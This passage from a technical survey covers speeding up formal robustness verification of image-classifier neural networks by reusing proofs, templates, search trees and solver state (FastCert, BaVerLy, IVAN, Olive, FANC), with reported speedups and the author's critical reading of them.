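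Das and colleagues measure this by the share of a layer's neurons that are jointly stable, meaning stable in at least a fraction p of the queries. For example, a layer of 200 neurons might have 10 unstable neurons in each of 20 queries. If the same 10 are unstable every time, the share is 95% at p = 1. If a different 10 are unstable each time, each neuron is unstable in only one query, so the share is 100% at p = 0.95 but drops to zero at p = 1. A steep drop like this means that different neurons are unstable in different queries.

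The experiments measured joint stability and match rates on 12 networks, each with seven layers of 200 neurons. For each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, one network had standard training, one was trained on the worst changes that an attack (PGD) could find, and four were trained with certified methods, which aim to make the network easy to verify. Each network was tested on 100 images. The main experiment used a single template and ran 1,000 queries per image, each allowing 1 to 30 random pixels to change.

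**Layer.** Almost nothing matched at the first layer, and later layers had higher match rates. Joint stability usually followed the same pattern.

Matches tended to appear at earlier layers on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Two certified training methods, SABR and TAPS, gave some matches at the first layer on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

Networks with standard or PGD training had lower match rates than those with certified training. The gap was mainly in the early layers on MNIST but persisted through the whole network on CIFAR-10. Match rates also differed among certified methods. At layer 2 on MNIST, the rate was about 80% with TAPS but below 60% with CPD, a method designed for patch attacks.

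Patches and rotations gave similar patterns. However, the early layers of the standard and PGD networks on CIFAR-10 had high joint stability but matched few queries. A neuron can be stable in every query even when its values vary too much to fit in one interval. Sampling some queries to measure the match rate directly is therefore more reliable than predicting it from joint stability.

### FastCert

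Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, does exactly that. Before the main run on an image, it decides whether to use templates and where to put them:

1. For each layer where templates could pay off, make sets of one, two and four templates.
2. Propagate 200 sample queries to that layer and count how many match each set.
3. Discard every set whose match rate is below ρ_min.
4. For each layer, keep the remaining set with the highest match rate. If no set remains at any layer, run the verifier without templates.

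They chose 200 samples because the estimated match rates varied a lot up to about 150 queries and then settled down.

The test queries came from Calzone and CoVerD, two verifiers for attacks that change a few pixels. A 28 × 28 image has about 80 million sets of three pixels, too many to check one by one. Calzone therefore checks larger sets, called blocks, chosen so that every set of three lies inside at least one block. For example, seven blocks of three pixels are enough to cover all 21 pairs among seven pixels. If bounding fails on a block, Calzone replaces it with smaller ones, or sends it to an exact solver if it can't shrink further. CoVerD, described in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), builds on this method and scales to harder queries.

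Templates are hard to apply to these blocks because the blocks vary in size and some let more than 100 pixels change. For each of 12 networks, Das and colleagues took 750,000 queries from each verifier, spread over 10 images. They bounded the queries once with DeepZ and once with plain interval arithmetic, which gives 48 comparisons. The fixed policy, taken from earlier work, always puts one template at layers 2 and 3. The table shows some of the results for Calzone's queries, with speedups relative to using no templates.

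| Network and bounds | Time without templates (s) | Match rate: fixed | Match rate: FastCert | Speedup: fixed | Speedup: FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large CPD, DeepZ | 6,309 | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| MNIST, large CPD, intervals | 4,966 | 62.9% | 98.7% | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| MNIST, PGD, DeepZ | 5,166 | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| MNIST, convolutional CPD, DeepZ | 4,781 | 68.4% | 72.0% | 1.08 | 1.06 |
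| CIFAR-10, standard, DeepZ | 5,071 | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, intervals | 4,298 | 0% | 0% | 0.86 | 0.99 |

These match rates seem to be shares of the queries that the verifier proved, whereas the cost model uses shares of all queries. On one network the match rate was 85%, although the verifier proved only 45% of the queries.

Verification with the fixed templates ranged from 14% slower to 1.91 times as fast as verification without templates. FastCert was up to 2.10 times as fast as verification without templates. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed templates, and faster in 46 of the 48 comparisons. On the PGD network for MNIST, the fixed templates slowed verification, while FastCert sped it up by finding layers where templates did match.

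In nine of the 48 comparisons, FastCert matched no queries, and using no templates was the best choice. All nine involved networks with standard or PGD training. In these comparisons, the fixed policy's speedups were between 0.86 and 0.92, while FastCert's were between 0.96 and 1.00 because FastCert lost only the time spent on sampling.

The average speedup of 1.13 compares FastCert with a policy that is sometimes harmful. FastCert's published speedups over using no templates average about 1.24, but half of the 48 are 1.08 or less. The large gains came mostly from fully connected networks with certified patch training. On convolutional networks, the templates could go only in the late layers, and the best speedup was 1.08.

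Das and colleagues also left out the exact solver that Calzone and CoVerD use for the smallest blocks, so a full verification run would gain less. A better search can help much more. Of the same 740 five-pixel queries, *FocusBranch* verified 641 and CoVerD verified 100. Even doubling CoVerD's bounding speed would probably not close that gap.

If a new task has at least a few hundred queries with the same forbidden outputs, and bound propagation proves most of them, it is worth making one template at an early layer and testing it on 200 queries.

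### Verifying similar inputs together

Templates use one proof to settle later queries. Another method proves several queries at once. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describe BaVerLy, a complete verifier that checks a set of images with the same class and the same allowed change per pixel. It works as follows:

1. Run each original image through the network and record the phase of every ReLU neuron.
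2. Group images whose phases differ in the fewest neurons, and take a small group as the next batch.
3. Bound each image's region separately up to a middle layer, which gives one box of hidden values per image.
4. Use a mixed-integer solver to check whether any point in any of these boxes leads to a forbidden output. If none does, every image in the batch is proved robust.
5. If the solver finds such a point, identify the box it came from and verify that image alone through the whole network. Remove it from the batch and continue with the others.

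Step 5 makes the method complete. The boxes are slightly too large, so the point may be one that no real input can produce, and only the separate check can determine whether any input does. That check reuses the bounds from step 3.

Step 2 groups images by neuron phase to address the same problem that makes templates fail. A neuron that is active for one image and inactive for another must be unstable in any region that contains both. Grouping by phase was 1.13 times as fast as grouping by two standard measures of image similarity.

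BaVerLy also avoids putting one large box around the whole batch. Suppose a hidden neuron outputs between 0 and 1 for one image and between 3 and 4 for another. A single box would have to allow everything from 0 to 4, including values that neither image produces. BaVerLy instead gives image j a variable I_j that is 0 or 1 and requires exactly one of these variables to be 1. If image j's interval is l_j to u_j and M is the largest upper limit in the batch, the neuron's value z must satisfy

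z ≥ l_j·I_j and z ≤ u_j·I_j + M·(1 − I_j) for every j.

Choosing the first image then limits z to between 0 and 1, and choosing the second limits it to between 3 and 4. The same variables identify the suspect image in step 5. A version that put one box around the batch at the input layer proved at most two images robust in 10 hours, while BaVerLy settled all 98 images in the same set in 1.36 hours.

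Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen compared BaVerLy with the verifier it builds on, MIPVerify, which checked the images one at a time. The table gives total hours for four classes per network, with up to 100 correctly classified images per class. The last two columns give the speedup for individual classes and for the first 100 test images, a mixed set with only about 10 images per class.

| Network | MIPVerify (h) | BaVerLy (h) | Speedup | By class | Mixed set |
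|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, larger convolutional | 118.3 | 41.9 | 2.8 | 2.6–3.4 | 2.6 |
| MNIST, smaller convolutional | 8.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1.4–2.4 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 57.2 | 22.6 | 2.5 | 1.5–4.1 | 2.4 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | 74.8 | 32.5 | 2.3 | 1.7–2.6 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 11.5 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 1.8–2.4 | 1.6 |

The average speedup over the 20 classes was 2.3. The largest was 4.1, which cut the time from 23.6 hours to 5.8. The smaller convolutional network had a larger allowed change in the mixed set, so its last two columns are not directly comparable.

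BaVerLy works best when nearly all the images are robust, since every suspect image needs its own check. At least half of the suspect images turned out not to be robust, and the network usually classified them with lower confidence. Verifying low-confidence images individually from the start might therefore avoid some failed batches.

The batches are small, with at most four or eight images in the main experiments. BaVerLy learns the batch size during the run by recording how many images it proves per second at each size. It mostly picks sizes that have done well and occasionally tries others. This was 1.5 to 4.5 times as fast as picking sizes at random, but the random sizes went up to 16, so a sensible fixed size would have been a tougher comparison.

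The choice of middle layer also affects the running time. On one set of 50 images, verification took 2.7 hours when the regions were joined after the first layer and 7.0 hours when they were joined after the fourth. BaVerLy first tries each layer on one image and keeps the fastest, which usually gave a time close to the best.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also compared their method with proof sharing between different images. On 88 correctly classified digits, BaVerLy proved 69 robust and showed that the other 19 were not. DeepZ, the verifier behind the templates, proved only 56 robust, and templates made it at most 1.21 times as fast. But the two methods' baselines differ greatly in speed, with DeepZ taking seconds or less and MIPVerify often taking minutes.

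MIPVerify is also much older than the leading complete verifiers. It averaged about 18 minutes per image on the larger MNIST network, using eight threads. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen did not test batches with a verifier that runs branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. The speedup could be smaller there, because such a verifier already bounds many sub-queries at once and joining images would give it more unstable neurons to split on.

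## Restarting from the old search tree after a network is changed

The methods for reusing earlier work have so far assumed that the network stays the same, but deployed networks often change. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, which makes a network smaller and faster. Pruning sets some weights to zero. Developers also fine-tune networks on new data and repair those that give wrong answers on certain inputs. These changes invalidate earlier proofs, because a proof holds only for the exact weights the solver used.

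A small change to a network's weights can make a true property false. In the two-neuron example, y = h1 + h2 never exceeds 2. If the weight on h1 rises from 1 to 1.05, y reaches 2.1 at x1 = x2 = 1, so the property y ≤ 2 no longer holds. Conflict clauses and templates from the old network may be false for the new one for the same reason.

Old splits remain valid on the changed network, because a ReLU neuron's two phases cover every input whatever the weights are. The leaves of the old tree therefore cover the whole query on any network with the same ReLU neurons. The old splits are also likely to be useful, because a slightly changed network behaves much like the old one on most inputs. If a neuron's relaxation error blocked the old proof, it will probably block the new one too.

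### The example with a new weight

For the property y ≤ 2.5 and the changed output y = 1.05·h1 + h2, the table compares a search from scratch with one that starts from the three old leaves.

| Fixed phases | Old bound | New bound | From scratch | From the old leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3.1 | open, split on h1 | skipped |
| h1 inactive | 2 | 2 | proved | proved |
| h1 active | 3 | 3.1 | open, split on h2 | skipped |
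| h1 active, h2 inactive | 2 | 2.1 | proved | proved |
| h1 active, h2 active | 2 | 2.1 | proved | proved |
| Nodes bounded | | | 5 | 3 |

The solver bounds every leaf again and splits any that it can't prove, so soundness does not depend on the two networks being similar. If the weight on h1 were 1.3, the leaves would have bounds of 2, 2.6 and 2.6, and the solver would find the counterexample x1 = x2 = 1. Even a tree from an unrelated network with the same neurons would still give the right answer, though probably slowly. Unlike conflict clauses, the old splits are safe to reuse even if the neuron numbers no longer match.

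Losing a leaf is still dangerous, because the restarted search would not cover every case. If the old run stopped at a counterexample or a time limit, some of its leaves were open, and the program must save those along with the proved ones.

### How IVAN improves the old tree

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method in a tool called IVAN. IVAN stores the search tree as a "specification tree", which records a neuron and its phase on each branch and the old network's output bound at each node. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* later adapted the method to explanations, where the input region changes instead of the network.

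Starting from the old leaves at best nearly halves the number of bounding steps if a fresh search would build the same tree. To save more, IVAN has to find a smaller tree, so it measures how useful each old split was. Ugare and colleagues use lower bounds, but with upper bounds, as in the example, the improvement from a split at node n is the smaller of

b(n) − b(first part) and b(n) − b(second part),

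where b is the output bound. The smaller value matters because both parts need a proof. A neuron's score S is its average improvement over all the nodes where the old search split on it.

IVAN uses these measurements in two ways:

1. **Reordering.** When the search needs a new split, IVAN ranks each neuron by α·H + (1 − α)·(S − θ). H is the solver's usual score for the neuron at that node, α sets how much weight it gets, and θ is the improvement that IVAN expects from a worthwhile split.
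2. **Removing poor splits.** If a split improved the bound by no more than θ, IVAN deletes it from the old tree. It keeps the branch whose bound was closer to the parent's, attaches it in place of the split, and discards the other branch.

The smaller tree still covers the whole query, because the branch that IVAN keeps no longer assumes a phase for the deleted neuron.

Ugare and colleagues illustrate the steps on a network with two inputs and four ReLU neurons:

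| Method | Bounding calls | New splits |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 9 | 4 |
| From the old leaves | 5 | 0 |
| From the root, with reordering | 5 | 2 |
| From the leaves of the reduced tree | 3 | 0 |

The old search began with a poor split that had two leaves on one branch and three on the other. IVAN deletes the split and the two-leaf branch, and the analyser proves the remaining three leaves without further splitting.

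Removing a split can also create more work for the solver. In the two-neuron example, splitting on h1 changed the bound from 3 to 2 on one side and left it at 3 on the other, so the improvement was zero. IVAN would delete this split and keep only the one on h2. But with y = 1.05·h1 + h2, the side where h2 is active then has a bound of 3.05, and the solver has to split on h1 again. This takes four bounding steps, one more than starting from the original three leaves.

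The opposite happens in the safe-radius example, where y = h1 + h2/2 must not exceed 1.5 and r = 0.7. The split on h1 again has an improvement of zero. If the weight on h1 rises to 1.05, both leaves of the reduced tree have a bound of 1.47, so the proof takes two steps instead of three.

### How much the weights can change

Ugare and colleagues prove that the old leaves still work if the change is small enough, but only for changes to the weights of the last layer. Let m be the gap between the property's limit and the worst bound among the old leaves. Let η be the greatest length of the vector of values entering the last layer, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. Let c be the vector of coefficients that the property gives to the outputs. If δ is the length of all the weight changes taken together, the old leaves still prove the property when

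δ ≤ m/(‖c‖·η).

This holds because changing the weights by δ moves the outputs by at most δ·η, and therefore the quantity in the property by at most ‖c‖·δ·η, which is no more than m. The theorem also shows that if the old leaves fell short of a proof by m, they still fall short after a change smaller than this limit.

In the example, the limit is 2.5 and every leaf has a bound of 2, so m = 0.5. The vector (h1, h2) has length at most 2, and ‖c‖ is 1, so the weights can change by up to 0.25. This figure is exact for the first weight, since at 1.25 the worst leaf's bound reaches the limit of 2.5.

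The permitted change can be very small on a real network. Suppose 256 neurons, each with a value of up to 1, feed ten class scores, and the property compares two scores with a margin of 0.1. Then η is 16, ‖c‖ is about 1.4, and the limit on δ is about 0.0044 for all 2,560 weights together. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, rounding them to 16 bits gives a δ of roughly 0.0004, which is within the limit. Rounding to 8 bits gives about 0.11, which is 26 times the limit.

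The theorem doesn't cover most real updates, including all those in Ugare and colleagues' experiments, because they change every layer. It would cover fine-tuning only the last layer's weights if the change were small enough. The proof also assumes the same query and bounding method for both networks, and a looser ReLU relaxation than the straight-line one used in most of the experiments. The theorem explains why reuse works for tiny changes, but only experiments can show whether it helps with ordinary updates.

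### IVAN's measured gains

Ugare and colleagues quantised five image classifiers to 16 and 8 bits and verified robustness properties on each version. The baseline used linear programming to bound each sub-query and a recent rule to choose which neurons to split. The table shows total baseline time divided by total IVAN time for the queries the baseline solved.

| Network | ReLU neurons | Bits | Old leaves only | Reordering only | Full IVAN |
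|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 512 | 16 | 2.51 | 2.71 | 4.43 |
| | | 8 | 1.07 | 1.64 | 2.02 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,508 | 16 | 1.62 | 2.15 | 3.09 |
| | | 8 | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.71 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,852 | 16 | 1.02 | 1.57 | 2.52 |
| | | 8 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 16 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.87 |
| | | 8 | 0.75 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 16 | 1.64 | 2.29 | 3.21 |
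| | | 8 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

Ugare and colleagues report a geometric mean speedup of 2.4 for these networks. The ten figures in the last column have a geometric mean of about 2.2, so they probably averaged differently, perhaps over individual queries. IVAN also solved 13 queries that the baseline could not, and never timed out on a query that the baseline solved.

Reordering alone beat leaf reuse alone in nine of the ten cases, even though reordering starts again from the root. Much of IVAN's gain therefore comes from learning which neurons are worth splitting on. This gain would probably be smaller for a solver that already splits well. The benefit of reordering also depends on θ. When Ugare and colleagues set θ to zero on the fully connected network, reordering alone gave no speedup, while full IVAN was still about 2.5 times as fast as the baseline.

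A few hard queries account for most of the time saved. Of the 660 runs that the baseline solved, 596 had old trees of at most five nodes, and IVAN cut their total time by only 6%. The largest speedup was 43-fold, on a query about the fully connected network at 16 bits. IVAN cut the time for that query from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 by reducing a tree of 345 nodes to one with 14 leaves. Without that query, the network's overall speedup would drop from 4.4-fold to about 2.7-fold.

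For ACAS Xu, the baseline was RefineZono, a verifier that splits on inputs, so IVAN's tree recorded input splits. IVAN was 9.5 times as fast as the baseline at 16 bits and 3.1 times as fast at 8 bits, and the published geometric mean speedup is 3.8. There was more room for speedup on these queries because the baseline's trees averaged 285 nodes at 16 bits.

These times cannot include verifying the original network, because that run would have taken far longer than 1.7 seconds on the hardest query. The speedup therefore saves time overall only if someone needed the first proof anyway and kept its search tree.

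To test larger changes, Ugare and colleagues added random noise to every weight and ran 100 queries per network.

| Network | 2% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

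IVAN was faster on all five networks with 2% noise, but slower on four of them with 10% noise. Ugare and colleagues consider even 2% noise a larger overall change than practical quantisation, pruning or fine-tuning.

These experiments ran on CPUs. Starting from old leaves could save more time on a GPU, because all the leaves are available at the start, but Ugare and colleagues did not test this. For example, a full tree with ten levels has 1,023 nodes, 512 of them leaves. A batched solver needs at least ten rounds to build the tree from the root but only one to bound the leaves.

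### Checking the most suspicious leaves first

*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented Olive, a tool that ranks old sub-queries by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. IVAN chooses which old sub-queries to bound but does not rank them this way.

The order in which the solver visits the old leaves matters mainly for SAT queries. With a weight of 1.3 on h1, a solver that starts with the leaf where h1 and h2 are both active finds the counterexample in one bounding step. If it starts with the leaf where h1 is inactive, it needs at least two. With a weight of 1.05 the query is UNSAT, and the solver has to prove all three leaves regardless of order.

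Olive evaluates a leaf by its depth and its margin, which is how far its bound on the old network was from violating the property. A deep leaf has less relaxation error, so a violation found there is more likely to be real. If the margin is small, a slight change to the network could make the bound violate the property.

The greedy version picks the deepest leaf first and breaks ties by the smallest margin. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, the old tree has four leaves at the same depth with margins of 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. Olive starts with the leaf at 0.5 and finds a counterexample immediately. Starting from the leaves in IVAN's order takes three bounding calls, and searching from scratch takes six.

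This strategy can get stuck if the new network differs too much from the old one. The balanced version therefore treats each old leaf like a slot machine with an unknown payout. It adds leaves to the search gradually, starting with the most suspicious, and chooses among those already added by the highest value of

R + c·√(2·ln(V)/v).

Here v is the number of nodes searched under that leaf, V is the total over all the added leaves, and c controls how much the search favours leaves that it has hardly explored. The same rule guides the search below each leaf. If a node is still open, its reward R is

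σ·(depth/K) + (1 − σ)·(p/p_min),

where K is the number of ReLU neurons, p is the node's margin, now negative, and p_min is the lowest margin in the old tree. A proved node gets a reward of minus infinity, so the search ignores it, and a genuine counterexample ends the run. On a second altered network in the illustration, the greedy version needed six bounding calls and the balanced version four.

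Depth has little influence on this reward. With σ at its default of 0.5, a depth of 20 on a network of 512 neurons adds only 0.02, while the margin can add about 0.5. In a test on 375 queries, the setting labelled margin-only had the highest average speedup, 7.67, and the one labelled depth-only had the lowest, 5.33. But the σ values published for these two settings match the opposite labels, so it makes sense to test both values before using either.

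### Olive's results

Zhang and colleagues pruned or quantised five networks to make 15 altered versions and ran 1,445 queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. They chose the allowed change for each image so that the old tree was reasonably large, usually 100 to 500 nodes, to avoid the trivial queries that made up most of IVAN's test set. The table shows average speedups over an ordinary branch-and-bound search for some of the versions, with the number of extra queries solved in brackets.

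| Network | Update | IVAN | Olive, greedy | Olive, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 8 bits | 3.59 (8) | 3.28 (5) | 2.51 (3) |
| MNIST, 2 layers | 12% pruned | 2.31 (0) | 34.89 (1) | 35.98 (4) |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 12% pruned | 2.92 (2) | 14.74 (3) | 14.99 (23) |
| CIFAR-10, base | 1% pruned | 1.79 (17) | 2.37 (12) | 2.33 (7) |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1% pruned | 1.74 (1) | 7.51 (1) | 7.34 (2) |
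| CIFAR-10, deep | 1% pruned | 1.92 (7) | 3.14 (5) | 3.18 (3) |

Both versions of Olive had a higher average speedup than IVAN on 14 of the 15 altered networks. The advantage came from SAT queries. On UNSAT queries, Olive and IVAN took about the same time, as expected.

The averages need some care, because a few very fast SAT answers can dominate them. If one query runs 400 times as fast and 99 run at the same speed as before, the average speedup is about 5, although most queries gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues did record speedups of more than 400 over IVAN on single queries. By number of queries solved, IVAN did better: it solved 105 that the ordinary search could not, compared with 78 for greedy Olive and 85 for balanced Olive. (Two rows of the published results are identical for all three methods, so one may be a copying error, but removing either would not change the ranking.)

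It is also unclear how much of Olive's gain depends on the old tree. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* used almost the same reward in searches from scratch and reported speedups of up to 15.2 on MNIST and 24.7 on CIFAR-10 over 552 queries. Zhang, Fukuda and Zhang reported speedups of up to 25 and 80 on 690 queries with a related ordering, also without an old tree. Olive's evaluation did not include a fresh search with this kind of ordering, so it did not isolate the value of the old leaves.

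A good counterexample search before branch-and-bound would probably reduce the advantage further. In Davis and Wu's tests, α,β-CROWN found all its counterexamples before splitting, and the order of the leaves would make no difference on such queries. Zhang and colleagues compared Olive with α,β-CROWN and found α,β-CROWN only slightly faster than the ordinary search on most of the networks. But they describe a machine with 60 virtual CPU cores and mention no graphics processor, so α,β-CROWN may have run without the hardware it is designed for.

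### When to abandon the old tree

IVAN and Olive cannot be applied directly when the architecture changes, because they require the same neurons in both networks. If pruning removes whole neurons, a program can delete the splits on those neurons and keep one branch of each split, as IVAN does with poor splits. The remaining leaves will still cover the query. *MUC-G4* (2025) instead takes small contradictory sets of constraints from the old proof and uses them to guide the search on the compressed network. If the old answer was SAT, it first looks for a counterexample along the path where the old search found one. For larger changes, such as new layers, a fresh search is simpler.

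**Many leaves reopen.** Each new split adds two nodes, so restarting from L leaves and making s new splits takes L + 2s bounding steps. A fresh search that builds a tree of the old size takes 2L − 1 steps. Restarting is therefore faster only if

s < (L − 1)/2.

With 201 old leaves, this allows fewer than 100 new splits. If each reopened leaf needs three splits, restarting is worthwhile only if at most 33 leaves reopen, or about one in six. Bounding 20 or 30 randomly chosen leaves first gives a rough estimate of this fraction, and adds no work if the search then continues with the rest.

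**The old tree is larger than necessary for the new query.** Zhang and colleagues pruned two CIFAR-10 networks by different amounts. With up to 3% pruning, IVAN and Olive had average speedups between 1.7 and 3.4. At 7%, the average speedups fell to 0.07 on one network and 0.13 on the other, and at 12% they fell to 0.02 and 0.03. A speedup of 0.07 means that reuse took about 14 times as long as the ordinary search. All three methods were equally slow, as would be expected if the pruned networks were easy to verify from the root but the tools still had to bound every old leaf.

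If that is the reason, bounding the root of the new query first would avoid most of the loss and add only one step. The amount of pruning alone does not reliably predict whether reuse will help, since reuse still helped on the MNIST networks at 12% pruning.

Trees can also become too large when a network goes through many versions. Without IVAN's removal step, each restart can only add leaves to the tree it inherits, even if fewer would be enough for the newest network. Running an occasional query from scratch shows whether the saved tree has grown too large. With a spare core, a fresh search and the restarted one can run as a portfolio.

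## Carrying bounds and solver state over to a changed network

A search that restarts from old leaves keeps only the splits and discards the bounds, conflicts, hidden-layer regions and internal solver state, some of which could settle parts of the new query with little or no further work. But this information depends on the old weights or input region, so the solver has to determine which of it still holds.

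### Warm starts inside a mixed-integer solver

A mixed-integer verifier writes the query's linear constraints as Ax = b, where A contains the network's weights and b contains constants such as the input limits.

At each leaf of its search tree, the solver solves a linear program and obtains a multiplier for every constraint. Adding up the constraints with these multipliers proves a lower bound on the quantity being minimised. The multipliers remain valid when only b changes. If the new right-hand side is d, the bound at leaf i becomes

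l_i(d) = π_i·d + β_i,

where π_i is the list of multipliers and β_i is a constant. The bound is therefore affine in the right-hand side, meaning linear plus a constant. The lowest value over all the leaves is a bound for the whole new query, and the solver gets it without solving any linear program.

In the two-neuron example, let both inputs lie between −r and r. At the leaf where h1 and h2 are both active, y = 2·x1, so doubling the constraint x1 ≤ r gives y ≤ 2r. The solver gets this upper bound by minimising −y. The same multipliers give a bound of 2 at r = 1 and 1.6 at r = 0.8. If the output changes to 1.05·h1 + h2, it equals 2.05·x1 + 0.05·x2 at this leaf, and doubling x1 ≤ r no longer bounds it. After the weights change, the solver can keep the tree, but it must solve the linear programs again, because old bounds and cutting planes (extra constraints added to tighten the search) may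 no longer hold.

Even changing the radius needs care, because the encoding also contains limits on each neuron. At r = 1, the sum entering h2 lies between −2 and 2, and the straight-line bound at the leaf where h1 is inactive gives h2 ≤ r + 1. This bound remains valid for smaller radii. At r = 1.2 the bound is 2.2, but h2 reaches 2.4 at x1 = 1.2, x2 = −1.2. If the radius may grow, the first encoding needs neuron limits wide enough for the largest radius.

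### What warm starts saved

Bosman and colleagues tested this approach with SYMPHONY, an open-source mixed-integer solver that can save its search tree and cutting planes. The commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi also support warm starts, but what they reuse is undocumented. In each experiment, the researchers solved a source query, then used the solver's saved state to start a target query with a different radius, image or network.

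In the table, "UNSAT → timeout" means that the source was UNSAT and the target timed out when solved from scratch. "Faster" includes the newly solved queries, and the times are averages for the target.

| Network | Change | Pairs | Faster | Slower | Newly solved | From scratch (s) | Warm start (s) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | Radius, UNSAT → UNSAT | 968 | 786 | 9 | 0 | 538 | 16 | −97.0% |
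| | Radius, UNSAT → timeout | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 3,600 | 877 | −75.6% |
| | Image | 79 | 36 | 12 | 12 | 1,333 | 218 | −83.6% |
| mnist-net_256x2 | Radius, UNSAT → UNSAT | 648 | 564 | 12 | 0 | 730 | 83 | −88.6% |
| | Radius, SAT → SAT | 120 | 4 | 116 | 0 | 142 | 731 | +415.5% |
| | Radius, SAT → timeout | 21 | 21 | 0 | 21 | 3,600 | 512 | −85.8% |
| | Image | 113 | 88 | 16 | 28 | 1,635 | 295 | −82.0% |
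| mnist-net_256x4 | Radius, UNSAT → UNSAT | 164 | 94 | 2 | 0 | 503 | 21 | −95.8% |
| | Radius, UNSAT → timeout | 140 | 140 | 0 | 140 | 3,600 | 341 | −90.5% |
| | Image | 39 | 26 | 2 | 12 | 1,804 | 65 | −96.4% |
| | Network | 133 | 54 | 43 | 12 | 978 | 350 | −64.2% |

When the radius changed, warm starts worked best between UNSAT queries. However, the 1,780 UNSAT pairs came from only 285 queries, so the same hard queries count many times. Warm starts slowed 116 of the 120 runs between SAT queries. These queries were fairly quick to solve from scratch, and SYMPHONY has no dedicated counterexample search that could use the earlier violating input.

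**Image.** The saving was large even though neuron phases and bounds from one image may be wrong for another.

Reuse across networks gave mixed results, with 54 pairs faster and 43 slower. Bosman and colleagues attribute the average saving largely to queries that had timed out. The 12 newly solved ones can account for at most 325 of the 628 seconds saved per pair, or about half. The pairs came from the study's three different networks, not from a network and its compressed version, so the study did not test the small updates for which reuse seems most promising.

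The averages may be too favourable, because the table probably leaves out targets that timed out again. SYMPHONY solved all 191 timed-out targets in the radius rows, but the baseline had 474 timeouts. A further 69 warm starts ended in an error.

The study's conclusion reports 300 of 474 timeouts newly solved and 301 of 1,128 cases slower, by 364% on average, whereas the rows of the table add up to 255 newly solved and 212 slower out of 2,455. Both sets of totals show a substantial benefit, but they differ on how often a warm start slows solving.

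SYMPHONY is not a leading verifier, and Bosman and colleagues warn against treating their baseline as state of the art. The baseline did not propagate bounds during the search, and doing so would probably have removed some of the work that warm starts saved. The tables compare running times but not answers. Anyone repeating the experiment should check that the runs with and without warm starts give the same answers, especially when the radius grows or the image or network changes, because a bound from the earlier query may no longer hold.

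### Adapting templates to a compressed network

A hidden-layer template is a proved fact on the old network but only a guess on the new one. FANC, the tool that Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, introduced, adjusts the guess and then checks it. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Make one or more templates at layer k of the original network.
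2. Run the image through the first k layers of the compressed network, and widen each template to include a small box around the resulting values.
3. Propagate each widened template through the compressed network's remaining layers. Discard it if this does not prove the property.
4. Match each query against the surviving templates as before, using the compressed network's weights.

Steps 3 and 4 use the new weights, so the result is sound even if the original guess was poor. Step 2 takes little time because it runs a single image, rather than a whole region, through the layers.

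In the two-neuron example, the old template let h1 and h2 each reach 1.25, the largest shared limit that still proves y ≤ 2.5. With y = 1.05·h1 + h2, the upper bound on y rises to about 2.56 and step 3 discards the template. A template that limited both neurons to 1.2 would still pass, with an upper bound of 2.46. Ugare and colleagues likewise found that templates slightly smaller than the largest possible were often easier to reuse across networks.

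The table shows FANC's results on four robustly trained networks for 2 × 2 patch attacks, after the weights were rounded to 16-bit floating-point numbers or 8-bit integers. The last column covers verifying both the original and the compressed network, including the time to make the templates.

| Network | Version | Templates still valid | Queries matched | Speedup on new network | Speedup on both |
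|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 16-bit | 75% | 99% | 2.25 | 1.80 |
| | 8-bit | 78% | 91% | 2.63 | 1.91 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 16-bit | 84% | 71% | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| | 8-bit | 85% | 68% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 16-bit | 54% | 88% | 1.64 | 1.29 |
| | 8-bit | 28% | 54% | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 16-bit | 48% | 59% | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| | 8-bit | 47% | 46% | 1.28 | 1.15 |

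Across all attacks and quantised versions, the median speedup on the new network was 1.55 and the maximum was 4.13. Much of this comes from using templates at all, which would also help on an unchanged network. Transferring them saves the time FANC would need to make new ones. On the fully connected MNIST network at 16 bits, verification took 30.7 seconds per image without templates and 13.7 with transferred ones. Making the templates took 11.2 seconds, so new ones would have given a speedup of only about 1.2 if they had matched as many queries.

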